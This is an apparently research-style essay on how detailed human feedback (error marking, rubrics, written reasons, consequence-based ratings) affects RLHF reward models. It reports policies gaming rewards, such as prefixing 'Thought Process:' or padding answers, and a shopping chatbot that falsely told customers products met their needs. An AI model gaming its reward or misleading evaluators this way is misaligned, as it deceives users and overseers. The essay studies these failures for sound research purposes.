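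An annotator could label every line of the installation log and find nothing wrong, because the only evidence of failure is a missing line. Finer feedback could even encourage overjustification: if annotators penalised every claim without visible support, a model might gain by attaching a reference to each sentence, whether or not readers needed it.

More comparisons don't always solve the problem. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant had switched off error messages, so the evaluator's choices can't show how much the evaluator would object to switching them off. This ambiguity remains even with unlimited comparisons and an exact description of what the evaluator believes. Lang and colleagues adjusted the training for the evaluator's limited view in four small simulations, and the adjustment produced the best policy in three, though they attributed one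 of those results to luck. The adjustment requires developers to know what evaluators assume about things they can't see.

### Separate rewards for separate faults

A single overall score lets a model exploit whichever quality impresses evaluators most. If padding makes answers look thorough, the model learns to pad them. With separate rewards for relevance, factual accuracy and completeness, like those Wu and colleagues used, padding raises the completeness reward but lowers the relevance reward.

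Training still has to combine these rewards, usually by adding them:

R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + w₃R₃

The weights w determine how much each fault counts. If the weights are equal and padding gains two points for completeness but loses one for relevance, padding still raises the total reward. A limit on each reward would help, since a model that already had full marks for completeness would gain nothing from more padding.

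Errors in the rewards also need to be independent. Suppose three sentences rely on the same false claim, and the annotator has a 30 per cent chance of catching it in each. If the judgements are independent, all three sentences pass 34 per cent of the time. But an annotator who has accepted the claim once will probably accept it again. If the first judgement settles all three, they pass 70 per cent of the time, the same as if only one sentence had contained the claim.

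Automatic judges tend to make the same mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of mistakes in automatic rewards. In one of them, nine leading language-model judges together were worth only about two independent votes. Human annotators may be more varied, but an argument that appeals to common human habits could still fool most of them.

Each additional label also gives the model something else to exploit. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a policy was trained to answer medical questions using a rubric, a list of criteria that a language-model judge ticks off. With a weak judge, the share of newly ticked criteria that the answers didn't meet rose from 39 to 65 per cent during training. A stronger judge prevented this rise, but other judges that didn't use the rubric still preferred the original model's answers on 78 per cent of prompts. The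 policy's answers met more of the listed criteria but got worse in ways the list didn't cover.

Some evidence favours splitting the reward. In another study in the review, a judge with a checklist trained better policies than specialised reward models did, although it was less accurate on a standard test. Metz and colleagues got less encouraging results when they averaged the rewards learned from six types of feedback and used the average to train simulated bodies to move. The average did as well as the best single type in one environment, but no better than a typical type in another. All six types described the same overall goal, so this is only indirect evidence about separate rewards for separate faults.

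### Random mistakes and exploitable ones

Some theoretical and simulated results suggest that richer feedback copes better with evaluators' mistakes, but they treat those mistakes as random.

*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) compares binary choices with graded preferences such as "slightly better", which are still coarse feedback. It treats each grade as an estimate of the share of people who would prefer answer A. If 80 per cent would, a binary label is 1 in 80 per cent of cases and 0 in the rest, which gives a variance of 0.16. A scale that also allows 0.5 for a tie can have the same average with a variance of 0.06, if the label is 1 in 60 per cent of cases and 0.5 in the rest.

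From this they proved that graded labels never give a higher Rademacher complexity than binary ones. Rademacher complexity measures how easily a family of models can fit pure noise. The lower it is, the more safely a developer can expect performance on training data to carry over to new data.

Researchers tested the idea with labels generated by an existing reward model. On unfamiliar examples, a reward model built on Llama was 76.7 per cent accurate when trained with binary labels and 81.0 per cent accurate with five grades. One built on Gemma improved from 82.4 to 85.8 per cent. On familiar kinds of examples, using five grades instead of two made almost no difference.

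The proof requires the average label to match the share of people who would prefer A. If a persuasive falsehood makes annotators exaggerate their preference for A, the average shifts, and a finer scale records the wrong value more precisely. Even when the condition holds, the labels measure what people prefer, so finer grades can narrow only the gap between the trained reward and human judgement. Real grades may also be less informative than simulated ones, because the strength of a preference in HelpSteer3 did little to predict other annotators' choices.

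Metz and colleagues added random errors to their simulated feedback. The rewards learned from ratings and comparisons moved further from the true reward than those learned from descriptions, which scored groups of similar situations instead of single attempts. For corrections, moderate noise sometimes improved the final behaviour, perhaps because it stopped the reward model from giving too much weight to tiny differences. However, the errors came from a fixed random distribution, so the agent could not make favourable errors more likely.

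Random errors do limited damage because they tend to average out. If an evaluator approves wrong answers at a rate ρ₊ and rejects right ones at a rate ρ₋, a right answer earns on average

J = 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋

more than a wrong one. With 30 per cent of wrong answers approved and 20 per cent of right ones rejected, J is 0.5. Training still moves in the right direction, but more slowly. In an experiment by Lv and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi review, a model reached 72.0 per cent on a mathematics test although the rewards for 40 per cent of its training questions were reversed. It reached 75.9 per cent with correct rewards. Not every model is so tolerant, and a Llama model collapsed when 30 per cent were reversed.

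The formula no longer holds when the policy can influence the evaluator's mistakes. An evaluator might approve 30 per cent of wrong answers overall but nearly all of those with an invented statistic. Such an answer receives about as much reward as a correct one, and may be easier to write. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their review that whether a policy can learn to trigger an error matters more than how common the error is at the start. For example, one automatic judge tended to approve any answer that opened like reasoning. After a policy was trained against this judge, 94 per cent of its outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:".

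Egashira, Vero and colleagues planted such errors in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026). They trained small models to do sums, using a checker that also approved any answer containing a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the model put it in front of mostly correct working, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent under a perfect checker. When the word was "python", the model wrote imitation computer code followed by an arbitrary result, and accuracy fell to 0.6 per cent. When the checker's errors were random instead, they mostly just delayed learning.

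Reducing the checker's mistakes didn't always help. In one version, the checker approved answers that were slightly too high or slightly too low, and the models' accuracy levelled off below what they could have achieved. Egashira and colleagues then had the checker accept small errors on only one side. It approved fewer wrong answers at the start of training, but the models ended up worse, probably because every remaining mistake pushed them in the same direction. Finer feedback could have a similar effect if it removed evaluators' scattered mistakes but left a consistent bias.

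They also found, more hopefully, that the model did not exploit a trigger that earned approval only half the time. Annotators may therefore not need to catch a trick every time, as long as the trick makes answers worse and they catch it often enough that honest work earns more reward.

A second toy calculation shows how training selects for the errors that evaluators miss. At first, half of a model's answers are correct, a quarter contain an obvious falsehood and a quarter contain a well-hidden one. As in the first calculation, an evaluator who checks a sentence catches an obvious falsehood 80 per cent of the time and a hidden one 5 per cent. The evaluator always approves correct answers. In each round, the developers train the model to produce each kind of answer in the same proportion as among the approved answers.

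| Share of answers | At the start | After five rounds, two sentences checked | After five rounds, all eight checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50% | 61% | 72% |
| Obvious falsehood | 25% | 10% | 0% |
| Hidden falsehood | 25% | 29% | 28% |

Checking all eight sentences produces a better model but hardly affects hidden falsehoods, which make up a slightly larger share of answers than before. They are almost the only errors left, so the false approval rate is now 95 per cent, compared with 94 per cent for the evaluator who checks two sentences. A study that compared the two formats only by this rate would miss the difference in correctness. The calculation is also optimistic, because it assumes that the model doesn't discover new ways of hiding a falsehood, which can happen in reinforcement learning.

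### Reasons that developers can audit

A developer who read the evaluator's remark about statistics in the study by Wen and colleagues would at least know what to check. If they saw only a "yes", they would have to search the whole argument for whatever had persuaded the evaluator.

Even with the comment, someone still has to check whether the statistics are real. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) proved a related point about automatic checkers. Suppose a checker approves the same answers in two situations, but the answers are all correct in the first and some are wrong in the second. Because the rewards are identical, so are the training records, and no analysis of those records can distinguish the two situations. Collecting more rewards from the same checker doesn't help.

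The proof concerns binary rewards, but the reasoning extends to marked spans and comments. If an evaluator would leave the same feedback on a real survey and on a convincing fake, a developer can't tell them apart from that feedback alone and needs other information to detect the fake.

Moya and colleagues tested one way of supplying that information. They trained a small language model to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules. The checker tested only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint in which only those two digits were correct. By the end of ordinary training, the checker accepted 99.4 per cent of the model's answers, but only 2.2 per cent were correct.

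They then audited accepted answers to find out whether they were truly correct, and used the results to steer the model away from wrong answers that had been accepted. Correctness reached 97.2 per cent when they audited every accepted answer and 95.2 per cent when they audited a quarter. The task had one obvious exploit and the audits were never wrong, so these figures are probably far better than developers could expect with open-ended answers.

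Catching errors early, through audits or closer checking, could also affect whether training raises or lowers correctness. Moya and colleagues ran simpler simulations in which 10, 30 or 50 per cent of the accepted answers were wrong at the start. With 10 per cent, training improved correctness. With 30 per cent, correctness rose and then fell, and with 50 per cent it fell throughout. How often audits are needed depends on the exploit. When Egashira and colleagues replaced their faulty checker with a perfect one at every tenth step, the models that had levelled off mostly recovered. Preventing the collapse caused by the word "python" took a perfect check at every second step.

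None of these experiments used written reasons. Reasons might make audits faster by letting experts check only the claims that decided a verdict instead of the whole answer. That depends on evaluators knowing what persuaded them. Someone persuaded by a confident tone may sincerely write that the evidence was strong, and experts would then start by checking the wrong part of the answer.

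## Are people harder to mislead when they must mark the errors?

Marked sentences, error labels and written reasons are only as reliable as the people who enter them. Researchers could test whether marking errors makes people harder to mislead by showing the same answers to two similar groups with equal time. The researchers would already know which answers were correct, and some answers would come from a model trained to win approval. One group would say only "right" or "wrong", and the other would mark any errors before judging. The better format would be the one whose group accepted fewer wrong answers without rejecting more correct ones.

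Several studies cover parts of this experiment. Some compare error marking with plain scores but have no independent record of the errors. Others check people's error labels against experts' labels, or change the judging task in other ways, such as splitting an answer into separate claims.

### Better judges or a better form?

Translation raises the same difficulty as chatbot answers, because readers can miss a wrong meaning in a fluent sentence. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) re-evaluated translations from WMT 2020, a competition for translation systems. They took ten translations of the same news articles for each of two language pairs, English to German and Chinese to English. People wrote three of the German translations and two of the English ones, and machines produced the rest.

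In the original evaluation, researchers and translators scored the German texts out of 100. Crowd workers scored the English texts on the same scale, comparing them with a human translation instead of the Chinese original. Freitag and colleagues then collected three new sets of judgements. In the first, crowd workers scored each segment (roughly a sentence) from 0 to 6. In the second, six professional translators per language pair used the same scale. In the third, six other professionals highlighted up to five errors per segment and gave each one a type, such as mistranslation or grammar, and a severity. The penalty was five points for a major error, one for most minor errors, and 25 for a segment too garbled to mark.

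| Judges and format | Ranks of the human translations into German | Ranks of the human translations into English |
|---|---|---|
| Original evaluation, scores out of 100 | 1st, 4th, 10th | 9th (only one scored) |
| Crowd workers, scores from 0 to 6 | 1st, 2nd, 5th | 2nd, 7th |
| Professionals, scores from 0 to 6 | 1st, 2nd, 3rd | 1st, 2nd |
| Professionals, marked errors | 1st, 2nd, 3rd | 1st, 2nd |

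From the first row (crowd scores) to the last (professional error marking), one human translation rises from tenth place to third and another from ninth to second. Professionals who gave plain scores ranked the human translations in the same places as those who marked errors, so expertise explains much of the change. A study that compared only crowd scores with professional error marking would wrongly attribute the change to the format.

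Crowd workers gave the best machine translation into German 5.11 out of 6 and the best human translation 5.31. Professionals scored the human translation only slightly lower, at 5.16, but gave the machine translation 3.95, which suggests that the crowd had accepted fluent sentences with mistakes in them. Freitag and colleagues think that crowd workers marked down the human translation in tenth place, a deliberate paraphrase, because they prefer literal translations, which are easier to check.

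According to Freitag and colleagues, error marking also revealed a wider gap between human and machine translations. However, plain scores run from 0 to 6 and error-marking scores from 0 to 25, so their points aren't comparable. A fairer measure divides the gap between the lowest-ranked human translation and the best machine by the gap between the best and worst machines. For German, the result is 0.59 with plain professional scores and 0.63 with error marking; for English, it is 1.86 and 1.72. By this measure, error marking separated human from machine translations about as well as plain scores did.

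Error marking revealed what kinds of mistakes each translator made. Machine translations into German lost more than four times as many points to mistranslation as human ones did, but human translators lost more for adding words that the original didn't support. A developer can't learn this from a plain score. Most of the detail was unnecessary for ranking the systems, because counting only major errors, or only accuracy errors, gave almost the same order.

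The two professional formats agreed much less about individual segments, with a correlation of about 0.5, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. This matters because training rewards individual outputs, not a system's average. It is unclear which format was right when they differed, because Freitag and colleagues treated error marking as the standard for judging the other methods and so had no outside record to check it against. The two groups of professionals also had no members in common, so some of the disagreement may have come from the people rather than the format.

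### Error boxes and confident answers

Most people who judge chatbots have no professional training in finding errors. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, gave crowd workers a form with ten types of error, including factual mistakes, irrelevance, repetition and unjustified refusal. The workers answered yes or no for each type but did not mark where the errors occurred.

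The first experiment used 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. A separate group of people rated each text from 1 to 5 using any criteria they liked. Refusing a reasonable request lowered this score the most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the material in the request lowered it much less. This is a reason to ask about factual errors specifically, since people who give a single score may let other qualities outweigh them.

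When people were asked about each type of error separately, they still let one type affect their judgement of others. Hosking and colleagues included some outputs that the same model had written for a different prompt. These were irrelevant, but there was no reason for them to contain more factual errors or contradictions. Annotators correctly marked them as irrelevant but also reported more factual errors and contradictions in them, even though the instructions had told them to keep the criteria apart and to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request.

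Hosking and colleagues suspect that annotators form a quick opinion of the whole output, which then influences everything they mark on the form. If so, annotators could also mark fewer errors in a persuasive answer. Someone who liked the street-tree answer would be less inclined to tick "factual error", even though the form includes that option.

A second experiment tested whether a confident tone has this effect. Hosking and colleagues generated 1,500 outputs, some with hidden instructions to sound cautious or authoritative, or to use simple or complex language, and others with no such instruction. For each type of error, they also checked 300 outputs themselves to estimate the true error rate. The table leaves out refusals.

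| Style of answer | Factual errors reported by the crowd | Factual errors found by the researchers | Most that the crowd could have caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% of outputs | 12.5% of outputs | 57% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

The last column is the crowd's rate divided by the researchers' rate. It is a rough upper limit on the share of errors the crowd caught, because it assumes that every error they reported was real. The crowd reported the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, where the researchers found the most. They reported the most in the cautious answers, which had fewer errors partly because those answers were shorter and made fewer claims.

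The same thing happened with faults that can be spotted without outside research. In authoritative answers, the crowd reported repetition in 1.2 per cent of outputs and the researchers in 10.5 per cent. Complex language had no clear effect on how many factual errors the crowd reported, although Hosking and colleagues had expected it to win trust as authoritative language did.

The researchers' 300 outputs covered five styles, so each percentage is based on about 60 outputs and could easily be off by several points. The researchers also knew what they were testing. Even so, a difference of 22 points for authoritative answers is too large to attribute to a few disputed cases.

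Hosking and colleagues told annotators to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google, but paid them 60 pence for each pair of outputs. At the median rate of over £13 an hour, that works out at less than three minutes to read both outputs, check the facts and fill in the form. The researchers also combined several people's answers by taking the most common one. If one annotator looked up a claim and found it false while the others trusted it, the error would usually be left out of the results.

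None of this makes error boxes worse than an overall verdict, because overall scores also rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68). Some of the assertive answers may have been better, though. Annotators who ticked the boxes before giving an overall score gave scores that followed the reported errors more closely than the other group's did. Ticking the boxes first therefore helps when annotators notice an error that they might otherwise forgive, but not when they miss it.

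Highlighting might have made these annotators read more closely, since they would have had to find the words that were wrong. The experiment can't show whether it would have, and a false claim that nobody looks up will go unmarked on either form.

### Judging one claim at a time

Another approach is to divide the answer before people judge it, so they don't have to decide where an error begins and ends. Researchers have done this with summaries, where annotators can check each statement against the original document.

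*LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 162 papers on long summaries and found 44 that had asked people to evaluate such summaries. In 37 of these, people judged the whole summary at once, and in six they judged smaller parts. None justified the choice. To compare the two methods, Krishna and colleagues collected judgements of 120 summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical articles. In one method, annotators gave each summary a single rating. In the other, they decided whether the source supported each clause, and the summary's score was the share of supported clauses.

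Three annotators judged every summary with each method. Their scores, on a 100-point scale, differed less when they judged clause by clause, with an average standard deviation of 7.8, compared with 14.0 for whole-summary ratings. The standard deviation fell most for the stories, from 18.5 to 6.8, but the whole-summary ratings of the stories came from an earlier study with different annotators. For the articles, it fell from 11.8 to 7.3 in one set and from 11.7 to 9.3 in another. Both methods ranked the summarising systems in the same order.

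Annotators can agree more without catching more errors, because averaging alone makes scores more alike. Suppose a summary has 20 clauses and each annotator misjudges one clause in ten at random. The standard deviation would be 30 points for a single clause but less than 7 for the whole summary, because most of the mistakes cancel out. Shared mistakes don't cancel out. If all three annotators accept a false clause without checking because it sounds plausible, they agree perfectly but are all wrong. Krishna and colleagues had no gold labels that could reveal such cases.

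They also found that annotators could judge a random half of the clauses and still rank the summaries in nearly the same order (a correlation of 0.89). That is enough to estimate how faithful a summary is overall, but not to decide whether to approve an answer with one false claim, because annotators would skip that claim half the time.

Software can help annotators find relevant evidence by pointing them to the source sentences that match each part of a summary. Krishna and colleagues tested such a tool and found it useful only when the summary was mostly correct or copied much of its wording from the source, since an invented claim has no matching sentence.

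*DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea of separate claims to the usual choice between two chatbot answers. Its interface uses GPT-4 to split both answers into short claims. It prints less relevant claims in lighter grey and draws lines between similar claims in the two answers. Annotators can still read the original text.

The researchers tested the interface on 160 people, each of whom made five comparisons with it and five with an ordinary layout. People chose the answer that counted as correct 66.3 per cent of the time with the new interface and 61.6 per cent without it, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.029). They took 18 seconds longer on average with the new interface. Among the 138 people who were not always fully confident, the improvement was larger, at 6.4 percentage points.

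The "correct" answer here was the one that earlier annotators had found more helpful, as recorded in HH-RLHF, a public collection of human preferences published by the AI company Anthropic. The improvement therefore means that people agreed more often with those annotators, and an answer could count as correct because its false claims had persuaded them. Shi and colleagues also removed questions that required specialist knowledge, where false claims are often hardest to spot.

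The interface changed several things at once, so it is hard to say how much splitting the text contributed. In a smaller test, 36 people were 66.7 per cent accurate with the full interface, 65.7 per cent without the lines and about 63 per cent without the grey shading. With 108 comparisons per version, the two reduced versions fell short of the full interface by one and four correct answers. The researchers did not test a version that only split the text.

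Splitting could make the invented survey in the street-tree answer easier to notice, since it would appear on its own line instead of between two sensible sentences, but it would look just as genuine. One participant in the study warned that with the new interface "you do not read the text as a whole". This is a particular concern for answers that mislead by leaving things out or by combining true statements to give a false impression. The shading adds another risk, because software determines which claims look unimportant, and a false claim in pale grey may get even less attention than it would in ordinary text.

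### Showing people what happened next

Developers can give evaluators more information instead of asking them for more detailed feedback. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) let people see the consequences of a chatbot's advice before they judged it.

The main example is a shopping assistant that can see the features of three products when the customer can't. In one case, a customer wanted the cheapest television that plays 3D films, but the listing for the cheapest model didn't show whether it could. A chatbot trained on immediate approval told the customer that all three could play 3D films, and the customer bought the cheapest. The customer was likely to be pleased at the end of the conversation. The rating depended on the customer's prediction of how the purchase would turn out, and the chatbot had just influenced that prediction.

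Liang and colleagues trained one chatbot on preferences given right after the conversation and another on preferences given after the outcome. Language models played the customers in training and simulated the outcomes. The simulation can leave out what the chatbot said, so the chatbot can't improve the outcome by making false promises.

The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop, 100 with each of the two finished models. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Buyers could return the product, and the researchers counted each return as regret.

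| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

True utility is −1 if the product fails to meet the requirement and 0 if the person buys nothing. If the product meets the requirement, utility is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so buying the cheapest one scores 1. Liang and colleagues did not report how accurately people judged individual answers.

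People's first ratings of the two models were almost identical, although one model gave much worse advice. For the model trained on immediate feedback, these ratings did not correlate significantly with true utility. Learning one extra fact led people to lower that model's average rating by more than a point. They still gave a single score for the whole conversation, so the feedback remained coarse and became more accurate because raters knew more, not because they answered in more detail.

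The whole session took a median of just under five minutes, but the researchers did not time the two ratings separately. The delay could be much longer in practice, although participants in the experiment learned the outcome at once. The second rating improved because participants received a reliable answer to the question the chatbot had lied about, not because they waited. Receiving that answer is close to being given the gold label.

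Many questions have no such outcome. Someone who reads the street-tree answer may never learn that the accident survey was invented, even if the city plants the trees. In the shopping study, too, people who bought nothing learned nothing new, so they would not have noticed if a chatbot had talked them out of a good purchase. The flight-booking chatbot in the experiment by Williams and colleagues learned a similar tactic, steering users away from booking.

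### Do people know what persuaded them?

There is some evidence that people judge more carefully when they have to give reasons. In *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020) asked crowd workers to rate how relevant web pages were to a search topic and give a reason for each rating. From more than 10,000 judgements, the researchers concluded that the reasons made ratings more reliable and easier to understand. According to the abstract of a related paper, *The many benefits of annotator rationales for relevance judgments*, experienced workers took no longer when they had to give a reason.

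Judging whether a page matches a search topic is different from judging whether a convincing argument is true, because the evidence for relevance is usually on the page. The evaluator who trusted invented statistics in the study by Wen and colleagues had also given a reason.

Reasons are also supposed to show developers what persuaded an evaluator. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wenbin Wu (2026; not the Wu whose annotators marked error spans) tested whether people can reliably report this. The test uses an effect that psychologists call choice blindness. In the original experiments, people chose between two photographs of faces, and the experimenters secretly swapped the chosen photograph for the other. Participants missed 87 per cent of the swaps and often explained in detail why they had chosen a face they had rejected.

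Wu asked 50 people to choose the better chatbot answer in each of 20 pairs. After some choices, a new page showed only the selected answer and asked for a reason. Four times per person, the page instead showed the rejected answer under a heading that said the participant had selected it. Participants explicitly objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, leaving 91 per cent undetected, and 39 of the 50 objected to none.

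One pair of answers addressed why Lucifer is called the morning star. A participant chose an answer about the planet Venus and its later association with the Devil. The next page showed the other answer, which wrongly said that Lucifer was a planet. The participant praised it for "specific and accurate information" and cited a detail that appeared only in the answer they had rejected.

Language models sorted the reasons according to which answer they described, and a person checked the results:

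| What the stated reason described | Swapped choices |
|---|---|
| The swap itself | 9.0% |
| The answer the person had really chosen | 34.5% |
| The rejected answer shown on the page | 21.0% |
| Neither answer in particular, such as "Good response. I like it" | 35.5% |

In about a third of cases, people seem to have remembered their real reason even though the wrong answer was on the screen. In a fifth, they gave a reason that could not explain their choice because it described the answer they had rejected. The vague reasons in the last row would be of little use to a developer deciding which claim to check.

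The 91 per cent figure probably overstates how many people were unaware of the swaps. In a questionnaire afterwards, some participants described them despite never having objected to one during the task. They may have suspected a technical fault, or thought it easier to carry on. The page also hid the other answer, whereas many annotation tools keep both on the screen.

The swaps came after people had made their choices, so they don't show that the choices were wrong. Many of the preferences may have been weak to begin with. Participants agreed with the existing labels for these pairs only 56.1 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The pairs came from HH-RLHF, which also supplied the "correct" answers for DxHF. This is another reason not to treat the accuracy figures in the DxHF study as a measure of truth.

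When annotators write a comment after giving a verdict, they may be defending the verdict with whatever is on the screen. Wu suggests having annotators state their criteria before they choose. Error marking can work like this if the verdict comes last, and highlighting spans while reading would at least tie each objection to particular words in the answer. But the crowd workers who filled in the form by Hosking and colleagues also had explicit criteria before they gave an overall score, and they still missed most of the factual errors in answers that sounded confident.

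## Does training on marked errors produce better models?

Annotators find some of the errors in a model's answers, and training can use only the errors they mark. Developers who train on these marks hope to get a better model than they would by training on overall judgements of the same answers.

Most direct comparisons support that hope, though the gains are usually small. They cover toxic language, long answers to factual questions, and translation. The studies below measured average quality, some with human judges and some only with software. None measured the false approval rate or otherwise tested whether the trained model misled its evaluators.

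### One reward model for each kind of error

Wu and colleagues tested their method, Fine-Grained RLHF, mainly on factual questions that came with passages from Wikipedia. Their starting policy was T5-large, a small language model trained to imitate 1,000 human-written answers. Annotators marked errors in its answers to about 2,850 more questions, and the researchers trained three reward models on these annotations.

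The relevance model takes the question and the answer as input. It gives each part-sentence +1 if it predicts no irrelevance, repetition or incoherence, and −1 otherwise. The factuality model also takes the passages as input, and it scores whole sentences. The completeness model gives the whole answer one score. Like an ordinary reward model, it was trained on pairs of answers, but software chose the more complete answer in each pair. The software compared the passage sentences each answer drew on with those used in the annotator's corrected version.

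Training combines the three models into a reward for every token:

rₜ = Σₖ Σⱼ 1(t = Tⱼᵏ) wₖ Rₖ(x, y, j) − β log [ P(aₜ | sₜ) / P₀(aₜ | sₜ) ]

t is the token's position in the answer, k runs over the three reward models, and j runs over the pieces of text that model k judges. Tⱼᵏ is the position of the last token in piece j. 1(t = Tⱼᵏ) equals one at that position and zero elsewhere, so each piece receives its score at its last token. Rₖ(x, y, j) is the score that model k gives to piece j of answer y to prompt x, and wₖ is that model's weight. The last term is the usual penalty for drifting from the starting policy. In this term, aₜ is the token, sₜ is all the text before it, P and P₀ are the probabilities that the current and starting policies give to the token, and β sets the penalty's strength.

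Wu and colleagues used weights of 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness. Suppose the reward models classify sentence 3 of the street-tree answer, which contains the invented survey, as relevant but false. Its last token then receives a reward of 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, before the drift penalty. If the factuality model wrongly classifies the sentence as true, the same token receives 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8.

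The training algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), credits each token with the rewards that come after it, and the credit shrinks with distance. The −0.2 therefore affects mostly the words of sentence 3. In ordinary RLHF, the whole reward is assigned to the last token of the answer, so it takes many examples for training to identify which words contributed to it.

### Less toxic text and slightly better answers

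For toxic language, the researchers used an automatic scorer, Perspective, instead of collecting marked errors. Perspective was trained on people's ratings of online comments and scores text from 0 (harmless) to 1 (toxic). The researchers trained one version of GPT-2, an early language model, with a single reward at the end of its text, and another with a reward after every sentence, equal to the drop in toxicity since the previous one.

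Suppose the text scores 0.1 after its first sentence, 0.6 after the second and 0.6 after the third. If an empty text scores zero, the three rewards are −0.1, −0.5 and 0, so the second sentence receives most of the penalty. The single reward would be 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, which differs from the sum of the three rewards, −0.6, by a constant, so both versions rank texts in the same order. Apart from some settings that the researchers tuned separately, the two versions differed only in where in the text the reward was given.

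The average toxicity of the worst of four continuations fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with the single reward and to 0.081 with a reward per sentence. The model trained with a reward per sentence also learned faster and stayed more fluent. Marking where a fault occurs evidently helps a model learn from a judgement, but it doesn't correct a wrong judgement. A toxic sentence that Perspective wrongly scores as non-toxic improves both rewards equally. Perspective also scored the finished models and no human judged the text, so the toxicity results depend on the same tool that supplied the rewards.

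In long answers to 200 test questions, human annotators found fewer factual errors after Fine-Grained RLHF than after RLHF on pairwise choices. They judged the fine-grained model's answers more complete in 19.5 per cent of cases and less complete in 9.5 per cent. The model trained on pairwise choices produced more irrelevant and repetitive text than the starting policy, while the fine-grained model produced slightly less.

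The two models were closer on overall preference. Of 200 questions, annotators preferred the fine-grained model's answer on 61 (30.5 per cent) and the other model's on 49 (24.5 per cent), and rated the rest as ties. If a coin toss had decided each of those 110 preferences, the split would be at least this uneven more than a quarter of the time. The evidence that fine-grained training reduces particular kinds of error is stronger than the evidence that it produces answers people prefer.

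These results measure average quality. The annotators had the passages to refer to and came from the same group whose marks had trained the reward models. If they tended to overlook a certain kind of falsehood, they would have missed it in both the training data and the test.

The rival method also relied on a weak reward model. Trained on pairwise choices, it picked the answer that people preferred in only 57.2 per cent of new pairs, where guessing gives 50. The completeness model chose correctly in 70.9 per cent of its pairs. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that overall quality is harder to judge than one kind of fault. That is plausible, but the completeness labels came from a matching rule, which may be easier to predict than people's preferences. A better preference model might have narrowed the gap between the two methods.

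The relevance model classified 69.6 per cent of part-sentences correctly, and the factuality model 77.8 per cent of sentences. But a model that always answered "no error" would score about 68 per cent on the factuality model's training data, because about that share of the sentences had no error. Many of the factuality model's mistakes came on sentences that reworded the passages instead of copying them, so training a policy against it creates an incentive to copy.

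### When padding pays

Rewarding every clean sentence gives the model an incentive to write more of them. Suppose a clean sentence scores +1, a false one scores −1, and the total is multiplied by a weight of 0.5. An answer with four clean sentences and one false one earns 0.5 × (4 − 1) = 1.5. Adding three true but unnecessary sentences raises the reward to 0.5 × (7 − 1) = 3.0, even though the false sentence is still there. Deleting the false sentence from the original answer would raise the reward to only 2.0.

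Wu and colleagues explicitly state the values +1 and −1 only for the relevance model. They say the factuality model works similarly, but their appendix on training the reward models gives no values for it. An illustration of the method shows factuality rewards of +0.5 and −0.5, which equal +1 and −1 multiplied by a weight of 0.5.

The false sentence lowers the reward by the same amount in the padded answer as in the short one, so a model that could do both would pad the answer and correct the error. But padding is easier, because it needs only facts the model already has, while a correction may need one it lacks. The model doesn't even have to be certain that a padding sentence is true, since adding it raises the expected reward whenever it is more likely to pass than to fail.

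The calculation leaves out the relevance reward, which is meant to stop this. At a weight of 0.3, that reward doesn't always succeed. An irrelevant but true sentence with one clause gains 0.5 for being true and loses 0.3 for being irrelevant, a net gain of 0.2. A sentence with two such clauses loses 0.3 twice, a net loss of 0.1. These figures assume that both reward models judge correctly, but the factuality model wasn't trained on such cases, because the researchers left out sentences with only a relevance error. The calculation also leaves out the completeness reward, the drift penalty and the limit of 200 tokens per answer.

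Wu and colleagues removed each reward model in turn to see what it contributed. The reward models themselves supplied the scores in this table.

| Reward models in training | Part-sentences judged relevant | Sentences judged factual | Completeness score | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 51.6% | 82.5% | 0.27 | 102 |
| No relevance | 24.9% | 77.1% | 0.74 | 179 |
| No factuality | 71.6% | 64.0% | −0.18 | 78 |
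| No completeness | 56.5% | 79.9% | 0.12 | 94 |

Without the relevance reward model, answers were about three quarters longer, and the policy copied large parts of the passages. Copied text is almost always factual by this standard and often adds something that the answer lacked, so the factuality and completeness rewards both encouraged copying, and the experiment can't separate their effects. Without the factuality reward model, the policy answered directly without using the passages, and its answers contained made-up facts.

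Small changes in weight also had visible effects. Raising the relevance weight from 0.3 to 0.4 cut the average length from 99 to 75 and the share of sentences judged factual from 81.6 to 76.0 per cent. Lowering it to 0.2 gave longer answers and raised the factual share to 86.0 per cent. Wu and colleagues present this as a way to adapt a model to different users, but developers have to choose the weights themselves because they can't be determined from annotators' marks.

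### Sums, averages and a single yes or no

Padding pays because the sentence rewards add up. Averaging them, or rewarding an answer only if it contains no false sentence at all, changes what the model gains:

| Answer | Sum, at weight 0.5 | Average | Yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five sentences, one false | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0 |
| The same, with three true sentences added | 3.0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| False sentence deleted | 2.0 | 1 | 1 |
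| False sentence corrected | 2.5 | 1 | 1 |
| One safe sentence and nothing else | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

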